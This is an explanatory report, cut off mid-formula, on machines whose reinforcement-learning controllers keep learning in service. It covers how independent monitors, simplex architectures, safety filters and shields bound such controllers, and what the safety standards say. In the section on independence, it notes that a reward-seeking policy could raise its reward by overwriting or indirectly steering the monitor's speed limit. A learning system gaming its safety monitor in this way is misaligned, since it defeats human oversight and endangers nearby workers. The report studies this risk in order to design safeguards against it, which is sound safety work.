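# Machines that keep learning in operation: can independent monitoring keep them safe?

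## What does it mean for a machine to keep learning, and how is machine safety normally shown?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a machine by trying actions, receiving a number that scores each outcome (the reward), and shifting towards actions that score higher. Engineers usually do this in a simulator and stop before they sell the machine. But an industrial machine can also keep learning in service, adapting to its factory's traffic, wear and products. This is a problem for safety engineering because the machine's behaviour can change after the manufacturer has assessed and sold it, when people are working beside it. One proposed solution is to leave the learned controller unproven and add an independent monitor, which is a separate, conventionally engineered device that keeps speed, force, position or other critical parameters within limits.

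One example is a driverless transport vehicle that carries pallets from a store to an assembly line, across a floor where people also walk, and learns its own routes and speeds. Apart from the learning, the vehicle is ordinary. *Industrial trucks* (2023), a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers both automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots as driverless trucks.

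### Learning by trial on a factory floor

The controller repeatedly observes the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, which consists of the vehicle's position, speed, load and battery charge, and the distances to nearby objects measured by a laser scanner. Perhaps ten times a second, it chooses an action, which here is a speed and a steering angle. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. After each action the controller receives a reward, and the learning program adjusts the network to increase the expected total of future rewards. Later rewards normally count for a little less, so the total has the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1. Because the program uses this total rather than just the next reward, the vehicle can learn to take a turn slowly when that leads to a quicker delivery.

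Suppose the engineers award 10 points for each delivered pallet and subtract 0.1 for every second of the journey. The long way round takes 60 seconds and earns 4 points. A short cut past the packing tables takes 45 seconds and earns 5.5. After enough journeys the policy settles on the short cut.

The vehicle can only find that short cut if it sometimes departs from the route it already rates best. Trying an action whose result the controller does not yet know is called exploration. According to *A quick look at safe reinforcement learning*, a primer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the usual technique is for the controller to take an occasional random action, even where that action is clearly unsafe. Even if only one decision in a hundred is random, a vehicle that decides ten times a second makes about 360 random choices an hour. Most of them will only twitch the steering,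 but nothing in the technique prevents the others from sending the vehicle towards the packing tables.

### Frozen, batch-updated and continuously learning policies

People call a machine "self-learning" under three quite different arrangements, and the safety problem changes a good deal from one to the next.

A manufacturer can train the policy in simulation, fix it, and sell copies. Given the same observations, a frozen policy will make the same choice next year as today (or choose with the same odds, if it contains some randomness). It still reacts to what the vehicle meets, which can look like learning. The vehicle will steer round a parked forklift, and it may take another aisle on a busy day. Because the policy is fixed, tests of the vehicle examine the same policy that will later run. The main worry is that the simulator differs from the real floor.

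With batch updates, the vehicles record their journeys, and the manufacturer uses those records to retrain the policy and releases the new version as a software update, for example every quarter. The policy is frozen between releases, so its behaviour changes only when a new numbered version is installed. Somebody can compare each new version with the old one before release and refuse to release it, or go back to the old version afterwards.

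Learning in operation removes that moment, because the policy keeps changing while the vehicle carries pallets. Two vehicles that were identical when they left the factory will come to behave differently if one works nights and the other works beside the canteen. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) describes the difficulty: "The program that runs tomorrow may make different decisions". The manufacturer of a frozen policy can also switch off exploration without losing anything, but a policy that learns in operation needs some of it, or it will mostly refine what it already does.

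Fraunhofer says that, for this reason, learning by trial is largely confined to simulation and controlled settings. A vehicle that learns by exploring among pedestrians is still mostly a future possibility.

### How manufacturers show that a machine is safe

The normal procedure for showing that a machine is safe predates machines that keep learning in operation. Its general form comes from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers cite as ISO 12100. ISO is revising the standard. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by IBF Solutions, a vendor of risk-assessment software, reports that two drafts were voted down and that a third went out for comment in August 2026. The 2010 edition therefore remains in force.

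In that edition, ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The designer first writes down the machine's limits: what it is for, who will be near it, how much room it needs, how long it will last, and what misuse is predictable. For the vehicle, these might include pallets of up to a tonne, dry indoor floors, trained staff and occasional visitors, and someone riding on it. The designer then identifies the hazards. The vehicle can strike a person, crush one against a rack, or drop its load. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk and decides whether to reduce it. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, adds that the designer must carry out this analysis as if the machine had no protective measures yet.

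Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They start with inherently safe design, such as a lighter vehicle, a lower top speed, or a gap beside the rack wide enough that nobody gets crushed in it. They then use safeguards to reduce the remaining risk, such as a scanner that stops the vehicle when a person comes close. They use information for the user, such as floor markings, warnings and training, only for the risk that is still left. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second of the rejected drafts, gives a practical reason for this order. Design features tend to stay effective, while safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. After each measure, the designer checks whether it has created a new hazard and, if it has, repeats the process.

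Many safeguards depend on a control system to carry out safety functions, which are functions of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The vehicle's protective stop is a safety function. It brings about a safe state, a condition in which the machine cannot cause the harm in question. For the vehicle, that is normally standstill with the brake on. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2023 truck standard requires the brakes to act when the power supply fails, engage automatically on loss of speed or steering control, and stop the truck within the range at which it detects people.

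A stop is only one kind of safety function. DGUV's handbook lists standard functions for electric drives that keep speed, torque, position, acceleration or direction within a set bound. So limiting a critical parameter is routine in machine building, and manufacturers did not have to invent it for learned controllers.

How reliable must such a function be? ISO 13849-1, the companion standard for control systems, grades the answer in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e. Where no product standard has already settled the level, the designer can find it by answering three questions:

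- Would the injury be slight, or serious and normally irreversible?
- Are people exposed seldom and briefly, or often or for long? Exposure more than once every 15 minutes counts as often.
- Could a person get out of the way?

An injury from a heavy vehicle is serious. The answers lead to level c if people rarely enter its aisle and it moves slowly enough to dodge, and to level e if people are there all the time and it moves too fast to avoid.

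Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a page of manufacturer's documentation, lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. The International Electrotechnical Commission has a parallel scale, the safety integrity level, and machinery uses grades 1 to 3 of it. The years in the table are simple conversions for a machine that runs day and night.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one in | Safety integrity level |
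|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | no equivalent |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The figure applies to the whole chain. If the scanner contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the logic 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake 3 × 10⁻⁷, the stop as a whole comes to 6 × 10⁻⁷ and falls in the band for level d. (The band alone does not earn the level. The structure of the circuit, its self-tests and the way the engineers developed its software count as well.)

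These numbers give the rate at which the protective stop fails dangerously. They do not measure the rate of injuries or how well the vehicle drives. DGUV separates random hardware failures, which have a rate, from systematic faults, which are in the system from its design onwards and which engineers try to prevent with careful specification, review and testing. A policy that drives too close to the packers is doing what its training produced rather than breaking down, so it has no obvious failure rate. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the standard's current section on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

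### Where learning strains the method

The procedure assumes that the designer can describe what the machine will do. Bragg, an engineer at the missile manufacturer MBDA, and Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, trace the difficulty to this assumption. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, relies on predictions made during design about how the system will behave and what it will encounter. The argument is valid only while those predictions hold, and somebody has to reopen it when they no longer do.

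A change in learned behaviour can be enough to raise the level required of the vehicle's protective stop. Suppose the designer assessed the vehicle on the long route, at walking pace, in an aisle that people seldom enter, and arrived at level c. The policy then learns to take the short cut past the packing tables at speed. People are now frequently exposed to the vehicle and can hardly dodge it, so the same three questions lead to level e, even though nobody has altered the vehicle and every component still works. DGUV's rule is to judge the chance of escape by physical means alone, because a control system can fail, so the designer cannot claim credit for learned habits such as slowing down near people.

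An assessment can cover any route the vehicle later learns if it assumes the worst case from the start, with the vehicle at top speed in every aisle and people always present. The vehicle must then either be slow enough to be safe everywhere or have a stopping function that meets very demanding requirements. The assumption about top speed holds only if something other than the policy enforces that limit.

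A second difficulty is that the reward need not contain any term for people. In the example above, it covers only pallets and seconds. Suppose the engineers add a penalty of 100 points for each contact with a person. If the short cut leads to one contact in a thousand journeys, the penalty averages 0.1 points per journey. The short cut still scores 5.4 against 4, so the policy still takes it. The long route scores higher only if the penalty is above 1,500 points, and the engineers would need to know the contact rate beforehand to choose that figure. Bragg and Habli point out that a scheme of rewards and penalties that is too protective can remove the benefit of learning, while one that is too liberal can raise the risk significantly.

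Exploration is perhaps the hardest part of learning to fit into the usual way of showing safety, because the machine deliberately departs from familiar behaviour. ISO's 2025 draft warns designers of machines in general not to take few accidents, or none, as a sign of low risk. The warning applies especially to a learning vehicle, because an earlier policy accumulated much of its record and its next random action may, by design, fall outside that record.

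ISO's documents differ in how they treat machines that keep learning. The 2025 draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence among the reasons why a machine may malfunction, next to power disturbances and damaged floors, and the third draft keeps a similar entry. The entry fits a frozen policy that starts to change. It fits much less well when somebody bought a vehicle because it evolves, and whether it applies then depends largely on what "unintended" means. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning, instead covers learning that stays within specific limits by design, and excludes learning designed to go beyond specified limits where the effects can be unpredictable. On that reading, the ordinary method can handle a machine that learns, provided that something keeps the learning within its limits.

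Bragg and Habli base a safety argument on the same idea. The system must be in a safe configuration, and whenever it learns, it must move safely to another one. If it cannot, it must move safely into a fail-safe state. Their workshop paper includes no trial, and they leave the evidence for each of these claims to later work. They also point out a weakness in their scheme, which is that the learning system must detect that it can no longer operate safely before it can fail safe. An independent monitor takes over that task from the learning system.

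However, they are wary of constraint. They argue that a system that is never allowed to do anything wrong may learn less well, and that tight limits tie it to its designers' idea of what is safe, which could be too pessimistic. Their paper closes with three open questions: how far to constrain the way such a system learns, how to build safety monitoring that evolves alongside it, and how far to let it write or update its own safety case. A monitor with fixed limits is a conservative answer to all three. It constrains what the machine does but not how it learns, it does not evolve, and it leaves people to write and update the safety case.

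Can such a monitor keep people safe around a machine whose controller keeps learning, when nobody has proved anything about that controller? If so, under what conditions can it do this, and how much may the machine change before somebody has to assess it again?

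## How does an independent monitor limit a learned controller?

An independent monitor sits between the learned policy and the motors. The policy may output any speed and steering angle, but its command takes effect only if it satisfies rules that engineers wrote beforehand and that learning cannot change. To write these rules, the engineers need to know the machine, its sensors and how it can hurt someone, but they don't need to understand the policy.

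### From the proposed command to the motors

Suppose the policy on the transport vehicle commands 1.6 metres per second, straight ahead. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest object with its own laser scanner and looks up the highest permitted speed in a fixed table. With 6 metres clear, the limit is 2 metres per second, and the command passes unchanged. With 3 metres clear, the limit is 1 metre per second, so the monitor reduces the command to that speed. If somebody is a metre away, the monitor discards the command and stops the drive. It could also replace the command with one from a simpler controller, such as a slow turn away from the obstacle. The policy outputs its next command a tenth of a second later, and the monitor checks it in the same way.

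*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover that works this way. Its laser scanner returns up to 300,000 points every tenth of a second. The monitor's software drops the points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. It writes these into a memory buffer that the learned controller can read but not alter. The controller is a small neural network, which the team trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then froze. It returns a forward speed and a turning rate through a second buffer, which the monitor can only read.

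The monitor then compares the three distances with its safety zones. If nothing is near, it forwards the network's command. If an obstacle is in the outer zone, it caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, and if one is in the middle zone, at 1 metre per second. If an obstacle is in the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and the network regains control only after a person acknowledges the stop.

In one test the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one scanner cycle. In another they doubled the network's output to imitate a cyber-attack. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The monitor capped the rover's speed in the bends, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. In ordinary runs the speed caps had no effect because the network could not output more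 than 1 metre per second.

A command can also arrive too late. On an inverted pendulum, the team's other test machine, the monitor checks every 2 milliseconds whether a new command has arrived and whether the pendulum is still in a recoverable position.

### What independence requires

The monitor is independent if no fault in the learned controller, and nothing it learns, can disable the monitor. This has to hold for every part the two might share.

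If the policy and the monitor both relied on one camera and glare hid a packer, the policy would drive on and the monitor would not stop it. The rover's monitor therefore does not use the camera. Nesti and colleagues point out that lighting and perspective can distort distance estimates from cameras, and that certified laser scanners exist whose data can be processed without learned software. The separation is only partial, because the network steers by distances from the monitor's scanner, and neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses.

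Processors raise a similar problem because neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose operating systems with unpredictable timing and many openings for attack. The two sides could run on separate computers. The rover instead runs both on one chip with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that gives each side its own processor cores, memory and ports. This saves space and power, but if the chip or its power supply fails, both sides fail at once.

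The monitor also needs its own way to stop the machine. On the rover, only the monitor's side is connected to the motors. In an industrial drive, the monitor can act on the electronics that power the motor, so the motor produces no torque whatever the policy commands. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017), a manufacturer's guide, describes this as the final link in the safety chain.

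If the reward favours quick deliveries and the learning program can overwrite the monitor's speed limit, raising that limit is another way to earn reward. Blocking direct access is fairly easy, but indirect access is harder to spot. For example, if the monitor chooses the speed limit based on a load weight that the policy reports, the policy can still influence the limit.

The rover has a mild dependence of this sort. Its side zones are small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. The team considers them adequate partly because the network's final layer cannot output a speed above 1 metre per second. Further training would not change this limit, but a redesign of the network or an attacker could.

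Having different teams write the simulator and the monitor helps guard against mistaken assumptions. If one team writes both and wrongly believes that pallets never overhang the vehicle, both will contain the same error. A second team may make the same mistake, but it has a chance of noticing it.

### The quantities and the drive functions

The quantity a monitor should limit depends on how the machine can cause harm. *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures* (Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two principles from the current ISO standard for robots that work beside people. Either the robot keeps a safe distance while it moves, or the force and pressure of any contact stay below what the body can tolerate. Designers keep contact within these limits by monitoring the speed of the robot's tool, its force and the state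 of its joints. The transport vehicle mainly needs to keep a safe distance, with a low speed as a backup.

Electric drives already include many of the necessary functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) names them in its safety standard for drives, and *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists most of those in the table below. The last column applies them to the vehicle.

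| Function | What it does | Possible use on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Prevents the motor from producing torque | Final step of a stop |
| Safe stop 1 | Slows the motor under control, then switches torque off | Protective stop when a person comes close |
| Safe operating stop | Holds the motor at standstill with power on | Waiting at a loading station |
| Safely limited speed | Guards an upper speed limit | Walking pace near the packing tables |
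| Safely limited position | Guards a range of positions | Height of the lifting fork |
| Safely limited torque | Guards an upper torque limit | Less push against a trapped person |
| Safe direction | Permits movement one way only | No reversing in a narrow aisle |
| Safely limited increment | Restricts each movement to a set distance | Docking in short steps |

DGUV explains that these functions are for people who must work on a machine while its normal protective equipment is off. The machine then moves at limited speed or torque, often in short steps or only while the operator holds down an enabling switch. Packers beside a learning vehicle have no such switch and are not watching the vehicle, so the same function has to protect them without their help.

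The name "safely limited speed" is also a little misleading. According to NORD's *Functional Safety*, another manufacturer's page, the function monitors the speed and shuts the drive down if it exceeds the limit, usually by a controlled stop followed by disconnection of the power. It does not hold the vehicle at the limit, so if the policy keeps commanding 1.3 metres per second when the maximum is 1, the vehicle will keep stopping. A designer can avoid this by clipping commands to slightly below the limit and leaving the drive function as a backstop. Pilz also lists a parallel set of monitoring functions that only report an exceeded limit, so they protect people only if another device acts on the report.

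Safe torque off has a limitation of its own. A motor without torque does not brake, so a loaded vehicle will roll on until its brake or friction stops it. (How much room that takes is part of the question of when a limit guarantees safety.)

### Limits in hardware, on commands and on results

A speed limit can sit at three different points on the vehicle, and it protects against different failures at each.

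The most robust speed limit is a motor and gearbox that cannot drive the vehicle faster than, say, 2 metres per second on level ground, because no software error or learned habit can change that. But the limit applies everywhere, so one low enough for driving near the packing tables would also slow the vehicle in an empty aisle at night.

A limit on commands can vary with the place and the distance to people, and it acts before the vehicle has moved. However, it limits only the commanded speed, and the vehicle may go faster than that with a heavy load on a ramp or with a faulty drive. The rover's wheels slid on the smooth corridor floor, and when it had to slow down, its measured speed dropped visibly later than the requested speed. Nesti and colleagues therefore set their caps by experiment.

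A limit on measured results catches an excess whatever the cause, be it the policy, the ramp or the drive. It does so only after the excess has occurred, so the designer must set the limit with some margin. The sensor must also measure the right quantity. A wheel sensor counts wheel turns, so it can miss the movement of a vehicle that is sliding with its wheels stopped.

It makes sense to use all three on the vehicle. Its gearing prevents it from exceeding 2 metres per second. Near people, commands are clipped to 1 metre per second, and a drive function stops the vehicle if it measures 1.1 metres per second.

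### A simple controller in reserve

Stopping works for the vehicle because it is normally safe when stationary. It does not work for an inverted pendulum, which falls over when its motor stops, and it can be a poor choice for a robot halfway across a road. In such cases the monitor needs another controller to switch to.

In the simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine most of the time, a simple one waits in reserve, and a decision module switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under the computer scientist Lui Sha, traces the design to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In the original design, as Mehmood and colleagues (2021) note, the reserve controller and the decision module must be trustworthy, but the complex controller need not be. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and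 to update controllers while a system was running, which is quite close to what happens in a machine that keeps learning.

In the pendulum example, the monitor combines two angles and two angular speeds, written together as x, into a single number, xᵀPx. The team calculated the matrix P from the physics of the pendulum and the behaviour of the simple controller. As long as the number is below 1, the simple controller can, according to the model, bring the pendulum back upright. When the number reaches 1, the simple controller takes over from the learned one. It hands control back only when the number has fallen to 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

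The rule depends on what the simple controller can recover from, not on the neural network, so it would remain just as valid if the network changed. Whatever proof there is covers only the parts that do not learn. This is the main reason to think that simplex might suit a policy that learns in operation.

Limiting a learned controller in this way reduces performance. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Their reserve controller steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drives at no more than half a metre per second. They used about 1.2 million simulated recoveries to find the distances and headings from which this controller could return the robot to the path. The decision module switches to the reserve controller when the robot is about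 to leave this recoverable region. The reserve controller then keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the length of the longest simulated recovery.

They tested two learned policies, one fully trained and one whose training they had cut short to make it unsafe. On a course with right-angled turns, with 30 runs per controller, the results were:

| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
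|---|---|---|
| Reserve controller alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained policy in simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Badly trained policy alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Badly trained policy in simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept even the bad policy inside the 1-metre limit, but it also removed nearly all the speed that the learned policies had gained, so the robot would have done about as well using the reserve controller throughout. On a gently curving course the fully trained policy lost almost no speed, because the decision module hardly had to intervene. A conventional controller from the standard robot software finished the angular course at 0.949 metres per second and stayed within 0.734 metres of the path. The trial is therefore decent evidence that simplex can contain a bad policy, but it does little to show that this robot needed a learned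 one. The 0.936-metre deviation is well above the worst case of 0.681 metres in the earlier simulations, because they did not cover such sharp turns.

Other researchers have changed the design. Mehmood and colleagues let the reserve controller be a black box too. It supplies a sequence of commands ahead of time, and the decision module keeps a stored sequence to fall back on. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a version for a policy that keeps learning on the real machine. In that version, the reserve controller takes over when necessary and also corrects the policy's unsafe learning.

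### ISO's palletiser, laser cutter and vehicle

ISO applies fixed limits to whole machines in its 2021 technical report on machine learning. Its first example is a robot that loads a pallet with pieces of varying size and learns to pack them better. The finished package must not exceed a certain size or weight. ISO concludes that the learning has no effect on safety, because the usual measures for a packing robot already cover everything the robot might do.

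The laser cutter keeps learning in operation. It cuts parts from sheet metal and pushes them out with 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups. When a part jams, the machine tries another way to remove it, and what it learns can be passed to all other machines of its type. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so nobody is within reach whatever the machine tries, and ISO again sees no need for additional measures.

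The third example is much like the vehicle on this factory floor. It has no fences around it, people may be anywhere, and software calculates the best route and speed. ISO does see an effect on safety here, because the vehicle may go faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or enter places without enough clearance. The wear on its brakes also becomes only partly predictable. ISO's remedy is to let the movement vary within a predetermined boundary and the speed within predetermined limits. Sensors detect people and slow, stop or redirect the vehicle, and the detection field changes with the vehicle's speed and position. A speed limit can also ensure that contact does no harm.

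ISO concludes that the ordinary method is enough, and that the risks of such software "can be completely addressed" provided the designer handles them according to the intended use and the manufacturer's specified limits.

That is a strong claim, but the document's limited scope makes it much easier to defend. ISO excludes learning that is meant to go beyond its limits, as well as safety systems that themselves use artificial intelligence, such as safety-related sensors. The claim therefore covers only learning that stays inside a boundary enforced by a conventional system. For that class, the conclusion seems logically reasonable, but the document does not specify how reliable the enforcing system must be, and most of the engineering difficulty lies in making that system reliable.

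### Why learned speed adjustment changes the verdict

In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) sort the same examples more strictly, by whether a manufacturer can show with existing methods that the machine meets the EU's Machinery Directive. They work at KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, and BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety.

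- **Case 0:** the control system's decisions cannot affect safety, and the design ensures this with the required reliability. The palletiser and the laser cutter belong here.
- **Case 1:** the decisions affect safety, but proven methods can assess them. One example is a die-casting plant that shuts down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range, with a readable, frozen decision tree to detect faulty sensors.
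- **Case 2a:** proven methods cannot assess all the decisions, but the design of the machine reliably prevents them from raising the risk above the accepted level.
- **Case 2b:** proven methods cannot assess all the decisions, and the design does not reliably prevent them from raising the risk.

Even for case 0, they require that the learned strategy not trigger the safety functions more often than assumed in the risk assessment, a condition that ISO leaves out.

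The driverless vehicle in both 2a and 2b learns to navigate in an area without fences, and protective sensors help it avoid collisions. The acceptable version adjusts its speed using conventional programming, while the unacceptable version uses a method that nobody can interpret and that keeps learning in service.

The difference matters because speed adjustment is part of the protection against collisions. A scanner that detects a person 3 metres away is useful only if the vehicle is slow enough to stop within that distance. When a conventional program sets the speed for each distance, an assessor can read the rule, test it and calculate how reliable it is. The learned navigation may then choose any route, because the same rule applies on every route. When the speed adjustment is learned, the assessor has to show that the learned part is right, and there is no accepted method for doing so.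 Mattiuzzo and colleagues object that nobody can show that the risk from the vehicle with learned speed adjustment is acceptable. They do not claim that it is more dangerous than the other vehicle or that it creates new hazards.

A vehicle that learns its speeds as well as its routes may belong in 2a rather than 2b if a conventional program limits the speed the learned policy proposes, because the protection then does not depend on what the policy has learned. This arrangement seems to fit the paper's definition of 2a, although the paper does not discuss it. A system that keeps learning in operation can also be in 2a. For example, the paper places a warning system that keeps learning to detect people near a large machine tool in 2a, because guards and sensors already protect people adequately without it.

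They list four requirements for the 2b vehicle to become acceptable. A recognised method must exist for developing the learned software, and somebody must be able to check its reliability. The safety function must reach its required performance level with the learned part included. A check after each optimisation step must confirm that the vehicle still stays within the limits from the risk assessment. If the policy changes continuously, this check would have to run continuously too.

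### An industrial design: the Fraunhofer envelope

*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), describes a recent design for the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi that goes beyond a single monitor with fixed limits. A simulated robot arm carries a workpiece to a target while a person enters its workspace in various ways. A program trained by reinforcement learning plans the arm's movements. The engineers started from a list of general risk factors for artificial intelligence, examined how each could affect the arm, and chose a countermeasure for each. The institute calls the full set of countermeasures the AI Safety Envelope and sorts them into self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures.

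An envelope of this kind can include checks on the learned program itself as well as limits on the machine. In an earlier framework from Fraunhofer IKS, for example, one layer keeps the learned controller within safety constraints, and a detector calls in an outside supervisor when the situation is unfamiliar. The supervisor can be a set of rules, a conventional controller, a safe stop or a person. Such a detector might detect trouble before any critical parameter reaches its limit, but if it depends on the learned program, it is less independent than a scanner and a speed table.

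Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece at its target. Each measure improved safety, and the full set improved it more than any single measure. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the learned program would have completed safely on its own. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable, though its account gives no figures for how often scenarios ended safely or with the workpiece at its target. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) are fairly cautious in the project's paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*. They write that their results "indicate" that the measures are effective, and they describe work on safety architectures for learned controllers as sparse.

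## When does limiting critical parameters guarantee safety?

Limiting a critical parameter guarantees safety if enforcing the limit keeps the machine in states where a safe action is always available. The guarantee then holds for any policy, including one that keeps learning while the vehicle works beside packers. If the limit doesn't do this, the vehicle can still hit someone even when the monitor enforces the limit perfectly.

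### Why the policy drops out of the proof

Suppose the state of the transport vehicle consists of its speed and its distance from the nearest person. The engineers want to rule out every state in which the vehicle touches the person while moving. All other states are acceptable at that instant, but some of them lead to a collision whatever the vehicle does next. For example, if the vehicle is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a packer half a metre away, it may be within its speed limit, but its brakes cannot stop it in time.

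If the engineers remove these hopeless states as well, the remaining states form a controlled invariant set. From every state in this set, at least one action keeps the machine inside it under any disturbance in the range the engineers have assumed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such monitors, therefore uses two sets, an allowable set and an invariant set inside it.

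The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the vehicle is in the invariant set. The policy proposes an action, and the monitor computes every state the action could lead to under the assumed disturbances. If all those states are in the set, the monitor passes the action. Otherwise it applies a safe action, which must exist because the vehicle is in the set. Either way, the vehicle is still in the set at the next step, so a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it.

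Control engineers call this kind of monitor a safety filter. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the same result, which also requires the machine to start inside the invariant set.

As with simplex, the proof does not depend on any property of the learned policy, so it holds even while the policy is exploring at random. The guarantee is quite narrow, because a vehicle that never moves also satisfies it.

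### Stopping distance and worn brakes

For the vehicle, braking is the safe action, so the invariant set depends on how much room the vehicle needs to stop. After the scanner detects an obstacle, the vehicle carries on at speed v for a reaction time t and covers v·t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

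d = v·t + v²/(2a).

A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, has a stopping distance of 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres. If the scanner's detection field reaches 1.2 metres ahead, the vehicle stops 15 centimetres short of a stationary obstacle.

If the brakes wear until they slow the vehicle at only 1.0 metre per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 1.43 metres, which is longer than the field. The vehicle will hit the obstacle even though it never exceeded its speed limit and the scanner detected the obstacle on time. Solving the formula for v shows that the highest speed at which the vehicle can stop within the field has fallen from 1.62 to 1.36 metres per second.

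A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second also shortens the gap until the vehicle stops. With good brakes, stopping takes 1.2 seconds. The person covers 1.92 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs 2.97 metres in all.

| Brakes (m/s²) | Person | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Highest speed for a 1.2 m field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | standing | 1.05 m | 1.62 m/s |
| 1.0 | standing | 1.43 m | 1.36 m/s |
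| 1.5 | walking towards it | 2.97 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 1.0 | walking towards it | 4.15 m | 0.44 m/s |

So the safe set depends on speed and distance together, and neither a speed limit nor a minimum distance can define it alone. The earlier speed table, which allowed 2 metres per second with 6 metres clear and 1 metre per second with 3 metres clear, stays within the safe set. Even with worn brakes and a person walking towards it, the vehicle needs only 5.92 metres at the higher speed and 2.62 metres at the lower. But the engineers also have to check the distances between the table's entries. If the limit stayed at 1 metre per second until somebody was 1 metre away, even a vehicle with good brakes would have too little room, because it would need 1.92 metres.

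Brake wear complicates the monitor's proof because it depends partly on the learned policy. If the policy learns to save time by driving fast and braking late, the brakes will wear sooner, which changes the braking strength used in the proof. The simplest remedy is to base the calculation on the weakest brakes that maintenance rules allow. For a standing obstacle, this lowers the speed limit from 1.5 to 1.36 metres per second, about 9 per cent. Someone must then test the brakes often enough to ensure that they stay at least that strong.

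### Shields: computing the set as a game

One formula describes the vehicle's safe set because braking is simple. When several rules interact, a computer can work out the set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended this idea to reinforcement learning, building on earlier work on shields for other systems.

The method treats safety as a game between the machine and its environment. At each step, the environment makes any move that a simplified model allows, and then the machine chooses an action. The machine wins if it never enters an unsafe state. To solve the game, the computer starts with all safe states and deletes any state in which some environment move would leave the machine with no action that keeps it within the remaining states. Deleting one state can mean that others must be deleted too, so the computer repeats the process until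 there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region W, a controlled invariant set.

The shield is then a lookup table. In game state g, after observation l, it permits the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next state. One version offers the policy this list before it chooses. Another lets the policy choose and replaces the action only if it would lead out of W.

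The shield often has to act well before the limit is reached. Consider a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To reduce wear on the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. A monitor that closed the valve just below 100 litres would sometimes be too late, because a valve that has just opened must stay open while up to 6 litres flow in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a threshold that was computed automatically from a game with 602 states.

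Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes no more than the model requires. It blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could then force a violation. A looser model permits more behaviour, so its shield is more restrictive and will block some actions to guard against events that may never happen.

A model that is too narrow does more damage. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the game counts this as a win for the machine, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the machine in operation. An observation that the model excludes at least shows that the model is wrong, so a designer could make the monitor stop the vehicle when one occurs.

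Shields can also use probabilities. The model is then a Markov decision process, which lists for each state and action how likely each next state is. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of action a in state s as

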